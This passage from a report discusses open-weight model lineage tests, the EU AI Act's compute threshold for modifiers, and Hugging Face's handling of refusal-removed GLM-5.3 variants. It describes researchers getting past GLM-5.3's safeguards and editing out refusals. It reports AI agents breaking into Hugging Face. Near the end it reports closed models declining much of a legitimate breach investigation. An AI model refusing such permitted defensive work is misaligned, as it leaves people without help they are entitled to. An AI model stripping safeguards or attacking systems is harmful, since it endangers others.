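Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one addition: a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the Kimi name prominently. Intelligibberish's *Cursor's Composer 2 Beats Claude on Coding* (2026) puts Cursor's value at nearly $30 billion, and a company worth that much very probably earns more than $20 million a month. On the wording alone, then, Cursor should have named Kimi. But *Cursor's Composer 2 started from Kimi* reports that Robinson said the use was consistent with the licence, and Moonshot didn't object. A copyright owner can give a partner different terms, so the deal through Fireworks AI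 may have replaced the naming requirement. The licence gave Cursor's customers, who weren't a party to it, no right to know what they were using.

Cursor released its next model, Composer 2.5, on 18 May. It started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, and Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total computation, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. On 20 November, two US House committees reported that Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Cursor is also training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

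None of this establishes whether Composer shares Kimi's refusals or politics. Programmers rarely ask a coding assistant about Taiwan, and Cursor's heavy training may have changed the model's answers. But anyone who wants to check now knows to compare Composer with Kimi, its base model.

### Relying on what makers declare

The easiest way to establish lineage is to read the maker's description. This works for a carefully documented model such as Perplexity's R1 1776, but much less well for the Hub as a whole. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that most models in public repositories have too little documentation to be attributed. The problem is worse for derivatives, because they tend to have shorter model cards than their parents and often carry a different licence.

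In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), a position paper, Horwitz and colleagues propose filling the gaps by examining the weights. Their atlas would represent each model as a point and each change of weights as an arrow from parent to child. Following the arrows backwards would reveal a model's ancestors and the data it has indirectly learned from. Most models have not yet been mapped. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* reports rebuilding a family graph of over 500 models from regularities in their weights, but the site hosts three million.

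### Testing two sets of weights

A narrower problem is to decide whether two particular models are related at all. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a statistical test for this. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the weights of the two models are independent:

$$H_0:\ \theta_1\perp\theta_2$$

In practice, this means each model started from its own random weights. A fine-tune is not independent of its base or of other fine-tunes of that base.

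The test relies on the arbitrary order of a model's internal units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and a developer could shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. When two developers train models from scratch, each unit's role depends on chance, so unit 500 in one model doesn't correspond to unit 500 in the other. Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights, so unit 500 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 500 in its base model.

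For each layer, the test takes the weights leading into every unit and measures how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. If π(i) is the partner of unit i, and the layer has h units, the statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between the pairing and the original order:

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\big(\pi(i)-i\big)^2}{h\,(h^2-1)}$$

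In a toy layer with five units, if each unit pairs with the unit in the same position, every difference is zero and r is 1. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and r is 0.3. A perfect match would happen by luck once in 120 tries with five units, but the probability is negligible with thousands.

For each layer, the test converts r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, and then combines the p-values from all the layers. For unrelated models, the combined p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the tester can set the false-positive rate by choosing a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.01 wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. This guarantee holds whatever data the models learned from, as long as one model's training treated all its units alike, as normal training does.

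Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, the smallest number the software could represent. Comparing Llama 2 with each of four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60. A cut-off of 0.05 would wrongly flag about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs on average, but a cut-off of one in a billion would still catch every related pair with practically no false alarms.

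### What tuning, merging and disguise do to the test

Further training barely weakens the result. Llemma, one of the 21 models, was trained from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of Llama 2's original training, and the test still linked the two with the smallest possible p-value. The $8 preference run described earlier used 60 million tokens, 1/12,500 as many. The test would therefore almost certainly link a cheap variant to its base unless someone deliberately disguised it. Composer 2 is a harder case because Cursor's training used about three times as much computation as the base model's, a far higher ratio than in any of these pairs.

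The method can also find partial relationships. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different architecture from Mistral-7B but includes some of its layers, and Zhu and colleagues identified shared parts by comparing the two models piece by piece. They also worked out which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. A merge that averages two fine-tunes of the same base keeps the units in their original order, so the test should flag it as related to the base and to both fine-tunes. But the test would also flag other models derived from that base, so it can't identify which fine-tunes were merged. It also can't show which of two related models was derived from the other.

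Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a sturdier one. Each unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, and shuffling one set requires shuffling the other the same way, or the model stops working. The sturdier test pairs the units of the two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still linked a Llama 2 fine-tune to its base when the researchers replaced any one of 32 large blocks of weights with a version trained from scratch.

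This version has no mathematical guarantee about false positives, so the researchers tested it. Across the 141 unrelated Llama pairs, its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and got 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at four points in training. The last figure would be a false positive at the common 0.05 cut-off, but it is far above the values for related pairs.

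### When only the answers are available

Cursor doesn't publish Composer's weights, so outsiders can't run either version. They can only compare what the models write, which is much less reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how much models differed in the probabilities they gave to the next token. By this measure, Llama 2 was closer to the original Llama and to Amber, both trained independently of it, than to its descendant CodeLlama.

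An output test can miss the connection between a variant and its base, especially in the models that have changed most, because fine-tuning is meant to change a model's output and a variant with new values will answer some questions differently. The test can also suggest a connection between unrelated models that sound alike because they learned from the same text. Llama and Qwen, for example, sounded alike after training on WildChat.

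Closed products can then be traced only through leaks or voluntary disclosure. Composer 2 was traceable because somebody at Cursor or Fireworks AI left a descriptive name where customers could read it. A company more careful with its labels could probably have kept the secret much longer.

### Why lineage doesn't settle who chose a value

A successful test shows where a model's weights came from, but the model can have values that its ancestors didn't. If a Qwen fine-tune argues against abortion, knowing that it descends from Qwen isn't enough to tell whether Alibaba, the tuner or the author of some public dataset is responsible. An investigator can ask the base model the same questions. If it also argues against abortion, the tuner probably inherited the position, and if it doesn't, the tuning is the likely cause.

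Sometimes that comparison gives no clear answer. Compression brought back the political refusals in Perplexity's smaller model. DeepSeek had introduced those refusals, but customers encountered them because Perplexity hadn't tested the compressed copy it was serving.

Values can also pass between models that a weight test would correctly classify as unrelated. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent even if it was trained entirely on another model's answers. Zephyr started from Mistral's weights and learned its preferences from GPT-4's ratings. Even a perfect family tree of the Hub based on weights would place Zephyr under Mistral and omit GPT-4.

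### The one-third rule

Legislators in the European Union had to assign responsibility anyway. The EU's AI Act puts most duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The Act left open when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses training computation, C:

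$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

Many makers don't disclose how much computation they used. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the amount, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

The 60,000-pair preference run from earlier took about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Compared with the lower of the two fallback thresholds:

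$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 10^{23}}{3.8\times 10^{18}}\approx 8{,}800$$

So the run uses roughly one nine-thousandth of the computation that would make its author a provider. Reaching the threshold with the same kind of training would cost about $70,000 in chip rental instead of $8. The threshold is usually higher when the original model's training computation is known. For an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, it is about 25,000 times the run's computation, and reaching it would take about 1.5 billion preference pairs.

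Retuning by companies also falls far short of the one-third threshold. Microsoft trained its version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 460,000 examples. If each example averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be under half a billion tokens, while developers pretrain models of that size on trillions.

Composer 2 is a rare exception. If Robinson's estimate of a quarter is right, Cursor used three times the computation of the original model, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, the figure is about 17 times the threshold. Cursor would then be a provider under European law, if coding models are general enough for the rules to apply. The Commission counts code as text and excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcription or chess. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that coding models should count as general because the same model can write software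 for a hospital, a bank or a car.

Composer might even fall into the Act's stricter class, for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Composer 2 exceeds that threshold if the Kimi base took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is plausible for a model with a trillion parameters, and if that computation counts towards Composer's total.

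The rule hasn't changed since the Commission published it on 18 July 2025. The EU's Digital Omnibus law amended the AI Act in July 2026, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects modifiers. The Commission's download page still offered the July 2025 text in late August. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. So far it has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

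### Who owes what

| Role | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Original provider | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| Modifier above one third | The same duties, but only for the modification and its data |
| Modifier at or below one third | None as a model provider |
| Deployer | Mainly disclosure, such as labelling deepfakes |

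The original provider keeps its duties when others build on the model, so Moonshot can't pass responsibility for Kimi to Cursor just because Cursor sells a product based on it. A maker outside Europe can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU market. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider, even if it hasn't changed the weights.

Makers of open models have fewer duties. If the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model, and the maker publishes the weights and basic information free of charge, the maker is exempt from the documentation duties but still needs a copyright policy and a data summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission accepts licences that require users to credit the maker, but not licences that limit use above a certain number of users. Kimi's clause requires credit,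 but only from very large products, so it isn't obvious how the Commission would treat it.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the new training. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Someone who stays below the threshold can change a model's politics or remove its refusals and publish the result without having to give the Commission any documents.

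A deployer is a company or person who uses an AI system professionally. Deployers have light duties unless they change what the system is for. In Hacker and Holweg's example, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system when its personnel department runs a few job applicants through ChatGPT, even if staff check every result. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027.

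Hacker and Holweg also argue that a company should become a model's provider if it puts its own brand on someone else's model, because customers then trust the brand. They would extend the Act's similar rule for high-risk systems to general-purpose models. A company that sold an unmodified Kimi as its own would then take on Moonshot's duties. That would give companies a reason to name the base model, which the one-third rule does not. Even a modifier who becomes a provider gives the technical documentation to regulators and other information to companies that build on the model, while programmers who use Composer would see only a summary of the training data.

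### Why the Commission chose computation

The Commission wanted a test that companies could apply without a laboratory. Developers can usually estimate a single number for the computation they use from the size of the model and the amount of data. The Commission thought it impractical to list all the tasks and abilities that make a model general-purpose.

Setting the threshold relative to the original model's training computation makes it fairer across models of different sizes. Training a large model on a given dataset takes more computation than training a small one, so a fixed limit could apply to people who tune large models while exempting far more extensive work on small ones. The Commission also expects a modification that meets the threshold to use a lot of new data, which may raise copyright questions, and to change the model's risks in ways its original maker couldn't foresee.

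The European Commission also wanted to spare small businesses. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". It acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule's scope is also narrow. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might have been. The Hub had close to two million models around then.

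### Computation as a measure of changed values

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a nearly useless measure of how far its values have moved. The small Llamas with opposite views on abortion took about $4 of chip time each, and editing out a model's refusals takes no training at all. Cursor's modification used millions of times more computation than the Llama runs, and its stated purpose was to produce better code.

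Hacker and Holweg make this objection about risk, citing emergent misalignment as proof that a small dataset can change a model's behaviour drastically. They also describe a company that tunes an advanced model on posts from the forum 4chan and gets a chatbot that spreads hate. Nobody would have a duty to assess the new danger, because the original maker didn't do the tuning, the tuner used too little computation to count as a provider, and a chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

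Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a short, structured review of what could go wrong, which they call consequence scanning. A modifier would become a provider by crossing the threshold or by creating a major new risk. Removing a model's refusals by changing its weights would usually make the modifier a provider, as would tuning on hateful or heavily biased data. They reject treating every fine-tune as significant until tests show otherwise, because that would burden small companies too heavily.

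Their proposal is better suited to dangerous variants than the Commission's rule, but it gives up much of the certainty that made computation attractive. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a risk is major, and a company reviewing its own model has an incentive to find that it isn't. Enforcement would also be hard, because refusal-removed models alone have over a thousand makers. Many of them may fall outside the Act whatever the threshold, since it applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

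Even a working risk test would not cover most changes of values. A model Perplexity trained to discuss Tiananmen, or one Rozado tuned to recommend right-wing policies, doesn't create the kind of major danger that consequence scanning is meant to find. This is probably for the best, since a test that covered such models would require European officials to decide which political opinions count as a significant modification.

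A chain of small modifications is a more practical weakness. Llemma's extra 750 billion tokens came in two stages, because its makers started from CodeLlama, itself a fine-tune of Llama 2. Together the stages exceed a third of Llama 2's training, but one or both could fall below the threshold when counted separately. Hacker and Holweg note that the Commission's April 2025 draft had a partial safeguard, under which a modifier would also have become a provider if the modification took the combined computation past 10²⁵ operations. The final rule for modifiers doesn't include it.

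### Liability for harm

The one-third rule determines who has to document and assess a model, but not who is liable if it harms someone. The Commission says its guidelines don't apply to liability law. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer and can be liable for defects in the part they changed.

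Hacker and Holweg want courts to use one definition of a substantial modification for both laws. If courts used the Commission's threshold, someone who spent $8 fine-tuning a model would practically never count as a manufacturer, however dangerous the result was, but they might under Hacker and Holweg's own broader test.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Other harms, such as defamation and discrimination, fall under national law, where courts look at what each party could reasonably have done. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions its software generated, once the company knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat people who fine-tune language models in much the same way.

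To divide the blame, they would test both the original model and the modified one. Suppose a tuned chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 40 of 1,000 trials. If the original model does so in 2, the tuner is responsible. If the original does so in 30, the difference could easily be chance, and the fault lies with the original maker. If the tuned model did so in 120 trials and the original in 30, the tuner and the original maker would both have contributed and could both be liable.

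This method requires a working copy of the base model. One of the few advantages of open weights being impossible to recall is that an expert witness could still download Kimi K2.5 and test it years from now. After OpenAI switches off GPT-4.1 in January, only OpenAI will be able to run the same comparison on the versions its customers tuned.

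## Hugging Face's removal of a GLM-5.3 variant and who sets the rules

European law regulates almost no one who makes a cheap variant, so Hugging Face largely decides what people can easily download. In early October 2026 the company removed a variant of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The variant's maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. Hugging Face left similar variants up and hasn't explained why. Licences, laws and other companies can also impose rules on variants, but each fails to cover a large group of users. For the largest models, the companies that run them for customers have the best chance of enforcing rules.

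### One removal among thousands of models

Stokel-Walker reported the removal in November for the AI news site Transformer. The maker advertised the model in its name as altered "for offensive cyber", meaning attacks on other people's systems. The maker kept other models on the Hub, including a second version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Users must accept conditions before downloading that one, and the maker says it declines just 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts offered models for offensive security, and one claimed to have tested its GLM-5.3 version by having it write working malware.

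The removal therefore changed little about what people could download. The deleted model may have differed from the remaining ones in ways that their descriptions don't reveal. But if Hugging Face removes a model because of its description, the maker can upload the same weights with a blander description.

Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model branded for attacks but not others. Perhaps it acts mainly on complaints, and nobody had complained about the rest.

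### What the Hub's policy forbids

The Hub's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, says in its analysis *Hugging Face Content Policy* that Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "designed". If it refers to how a maker describes a model, the deleted version broke the rule, and so do some that are still up. If it refers to training, most models with their refusals removed would be allowed whatever their makers claim, because removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything about attacking computers. But Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A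 rule about training therefore fits the original better than its altered copies, but deleting the original would also take a tool away from people who defend computer systems.

Another clause could apply much more broadly. It requires users to take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that others could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Removing a model's refusals increases that risk, since they normally cover both subjects. A strict reading would rule out most of the refusal-removed models on the Hub, including those whose makers never mention hacking, but Hugging Face evidently doesn't read the clause that way.

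Under one clause of its rules, Hugging Face also judges some content case by case as new risks emerge. ConductAtlas points out that the clause sets no criteria or procedure for these decisions and doesn't require the company to notify the uploader.

Part of the problem is that Hugging Face had other harms in mind. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as a guiding idea, both for what users see and for how content represents people. Consent is a suitable test for fake images of real people, who can object to their use, but it is less helpful with an altered language model, because nobody knows in advance who the victim of an attack will be.

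Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly before. It deleted several models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but left up models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder removed one of the Xi models, objecting to its political purpose and to impersonation without consent.

### What Anthropic measured

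Z.ai had treated GLM-5.3 as risky. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, giving selected security partners access first. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, normally only the training remains in a downloaded copy.

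In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report tests they ran for Anthropic on GLM-5.3's ability to build working attacks and the strength of its safeguards. Vonk (2026) gives the main scores in *Open weights, no brakes*. In 410 attempts to turn known browser bugs into complete attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of this ability, succeeded 56 times. This difference could easily be chance. On 100 tasks with other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos on 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, failed them all.

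CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, ranked GLM-5.3 lower. It called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, but about four months behind the best American ones. On the browser benchmark it gave GLM-5.3 a score of 61.1%, compared with 100% for the best American result. CAISI took the best of three attempts and awarded partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the best of three would succeed 32% of the time:

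$$1-(1-0.12)^3\approx 0.32$$

Partial credit and differences in the test setup would have to explain the rest.

GLM-5.2 was about as far behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared its cyber skills to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The results on safeguards are more relevant to the Hub. In simulated tests, Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while their attacks on safeguarded Claude models failed. They reached 64% without changing the weights. After they removed the model's refusals, it complied in all 50 trials, though the true rate could be as low as 94%. In a separate test, the altered model still refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%. It answered science questions as well as before.

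Vonk estimates that removing the model's safeguards cost about $4,400 in chip time, and would cost about $1,200 for a team that had done it before. Altered versions were online within days of the weights' release. Deleting all of them would still have left the original model, which complied with requests it was meant to refuse in most of Anthropic's trials when prompted the right way.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, so the findings suit its business. But CAISI, which has no product to sell, also found the model unusually capable.

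### Private changes and mass distribution

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering the modified models to everyone is different. He called the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warned at a conference that capabilities close to the best are now available to anyone, whatever their intentions.

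The effect of distributing an altered model depends on the attacker. Someone who downloads an altered GLM-5.3 saves between $1,200 and $4,400, and doesn't need the skill or time to alter it themselves. But renting the chips to run even a compressed copy costs about $350 a day, so the saving covers three to thirteen days of use. An organised criminal group would hardly notice the difference, but amateurs probably would, since convenience has strongly influenced who makes and uses refusal-removed models. Woodward's distinction is therefore strongest for people with little skill, who are also the least likely to carry out a sophisticated attack without help.

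Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls what it removes "censorship". In his view, the tool just turns a model into "an answering machine". His account fits most of the thousands of refusal-removed models fairly well, since many are used for sexual role-play and fiction, and some of what makers train models to refuse really is censorship, as DeepSeek-R1's answers on Tiananmen show. But it fits GLM-5.3 poorly, because that model can do far more than answer questions. When one of Anthropic's researchers left it working on a popular browser for a day, with under an hour of human attention, it found unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads a visitor's files.

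Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues laid the scientific foundations for editing refusals out of a model's weights, feels "a bit torn". They found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. The finding helps people remove refusals, but it also showed developers how fragile their safeguards were, which they needed to know before relying on them. Unlike a researcher, Hugging Face can't stay undecided about whether the Hub should host the edited models, because leaving one up is also a decision.

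Advocates of open models mostly argue that the danger is smaller than the warnings implied, and that defenders gain too. Nathan Lambert, one of the best known, wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month by then, with little visible effect. A run of critical software flaws, nicknamed Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

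Lambert makes a good point that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from any Firefox user who opened it, but a criminal would still need to get people to visit the page. Each further step gives defenders another chance to stop the attack. But successful attackers try to stay hidden, so a month or two without reported attacks after a release is weak evidence that it did no harm.

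Z.ai argues for openness on grounds of fairness, saying that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have the tools that Anthropic reserves for selected partners. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. Restricted access has also helped Anthropic's partners, who used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The disagreement is about whether defenders without such access can repair their systems faster than attackers can exploit them, and many small organisations are slow to install repairs.

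### Where someone could enforce a rule

Several people and companies handle a variant between its base model and its users, and each could set conditions.

| Who sets the rule | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The original maker, through its licence | Companies with a reputation and assets to lose | Anonymous tuners, and everyone if the licence sets no limits |
| The hosting platform | People who look for models in the usual place | People who use other sites, or make their own variants |
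| The company that runs the model | Everyone who relies on its chips | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| The application's developer | Users of that product | Users of products built for the forbidden purpose |
| Legislators and courts | Identifiable people and companies in their territory | Makers who are anonymous or abroad |

Licences are the weakest of these. All ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published rules on how people may use their models, but only three disclosed how they enforce them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Makers of derivatives often replace a restrictive licence with a looser one. According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights under the MIT licence, which allows people to use a model for nearly anything.

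A platform can act faster, without having to identify anyone or prove harm in court, but its users can move elsewhere. Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from card payment processors. Its users then copied more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face in an organised effort to preserve them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Payment processors can therefore influence a site's rules too, but only if the site needs to take money. Refusal-removed language models are even harder to remove permanently because copies already exist on other accounts and sites.

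Companies that run models have more control, because customers' requests pass through their servers. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes how Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts. A company that hosts open models could screen requests in the same way, or decline to run variants that no longer refuse harmful requests. This would affect most people who want to use a model as large as GLM-5.3, since few have the chips to run it themselves. It would not affect models that fit on a laptop, and smaller models are becoming more capable. Vonk reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 also built a working browser attack from a known bug, in a session that would have cost about $20 at Z.ai's prices.

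Application developers know best what their products are for. The developer of a children's tutor can block subjects that a hospital's assistant has to discuss, whichever model each one uses. But leaving the rules to developers gives no protection against those who want the harmful behaviour.

Computer-crime laws apply to an attack regardless of which model the attacker used. ConductAtlas connects the Hub's ban on malicious code to the American and British laws. These laws can deter people the police could find, but they usually apply only after someone has attempted an attack, and they don't cover a tuner who only changed a model and published it. The European duties for model providers apply earlier, before any attack, but few tuners use enough computation to trigger them.

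No single rule in this list would stop a skilled, well-funded group from using an altered model, but several together could make it harder for everyone else. The two most useful are probably screening by the companies that run large models and consistent removals by the biggest platform.

### Nvidia buys the platform

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. By November Stokel-Walker was describing the purchase as complete. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every builder and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it. He had also recently co-written an open letter in favour of open weights.

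The promise covers builders, clouds and chips. Nvidia could keep it with either strict or loose rules on individual models, so it gives little indication of how the company will treat models whose refusals have been removed. Nvidia's interests seem to favour loose rules, because people who download a model need chips to run it and the company publishes many models on the Hub itself. But it also sells to governments and large companies, and a serious attack using a model from its own platform would be embarrassing.

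Cost is a weaker excuse for uneven moderation now that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. The Hub gains about 2,500 models a day. If a reviewer on $30 an hour spent an hour on each, the work would cost about $27 million a year, or 18% of that revenue. Few companies of Hugging Face's size would pay that much, but Nvidia could easily do so. Most models don't need an hour of review, and reviewing only those tagged or named as lacking refusals would cost far less.

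The sale also complicates one of the main arguments for open weights. Huang argued in his letter that they help spread leadership in AI among many companies and institutions, but after the sale, one of the world's most powerful technology companies will own the main place where people share them.

### The argument in Washington

In June, some people in the industry still doubted that Chinese developers could keep up. Pukar Hamal, who runs the software company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). By early August, the US was considering a ban on open-weight AI (Udinmwen, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Both sides of the debate could cite a July attack in which AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face and GLM-5.2, a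 Chinese open model, had helped contain the breach.

GLM-5.3 intensified the dispute over open models. Three days after Z.ai announced it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with cyber skills near the state of the art. Anthropic published its study in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for caution, while Huang wants the United States to develop more open models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch, accuses closed developers of lobbying to hamper open competitors now that these have almost caught up. Both camps have commercial motives, since closed developers lose customers to free models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them.

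As of November, people could still download GLM-5.3 and altered versions of it from the Hub, so no ban covering these models had taken effect. A ban would probably work best against American platforms and American companies that run Chinese models for customers. It couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded or close Alibaba's ModelScope. It might even reduce American influence over variants, if tuners abroad kept using Chinese sites while American makers could no longer publish alternatives.

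### Pluralism and a common minimum

The argument about cyberattacks is part of a more general one about who should decide what models refuse. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that openness decentralises power, so that many people can work on "AI that reflects their needs and values". Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. If a few companies choose the defaults for everyone, their mistakes and political preferences also affect everyone.

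The same newsletter acknowledges that openness comes with less control over risk. Fasano and colleagues think this loss of control outweighs much of the benefit of openness in a model like GLM-5.3, because they expect its weak safeguards to make malicious actors significantly more capable. Kurtz makes a similar complaint. Both want there to be a few things that no widely available model will do for a stranger, but neither objects to models that give different answers about abortion or Taiwan.

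The two positions are compatible in principle, and Perplexity's R1 1776 is close to an example. Its smaller version discussed subjects that China censors but still refused dangerous requests, so users who wanted different politics didn't have to accept a model without limits. Most models with refusals removed lose those limits but keep their original politics, so they add very little pluralism.

However, removing every refusal with an automated tool is much easier than changing one set of refusals and leaving the others mostly alone, as Perplexity did. People who only want a model to stop declining harmless requests will often choose the tool, and the resulting model will also help with things they never wanted it to help with.

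The best objection to a common minimum is about who would write it. Nearly everyone would ban sexual material involving children, and almost as many would ban help with mass-casualty weapons. People agree less about other rules. A rule against "malicious code" would stop a security tester as well as a criminal, and Hugging Face applied a rule about political impersonation to protect Xi Jinping but not Joe Biden. People who distrust the company's judgement on such cases have some reason to prefer no rule to one that can be expanded. But this is a better argument for keeping the list short and publishing the reasons for each removal than for having no list. With its GLM-5.3 variants, Hugging Face has so far neither kept the list short nor published its reasons.

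Even a short list of minimum rules could be only partly enforced. For models that run on a laptop, compliance now depends on users' choices and on the police. The largest models need expensive chips, so a few companies can still insist on the rules, but only until smaller models can do the same work.

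## What frontier labs still control

A company that screens requests can control what its customers do with AI only if they can't switch to another model. In July 2026, Hugging Face was using Anthropic's models to investigate a break-in to its own systems, but the models declined much of the work. Hugging Face's engineers finished the investigation on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Open models now trail the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months, depending on the task, and usually cost far less. Frontier labs therefore have little control over skilled users who want to switch. They have more control over the hundreds of millions of people who use a chatbot without modifying it, and over work that only the newest closed models can do.

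### The investigation at Hugging Face

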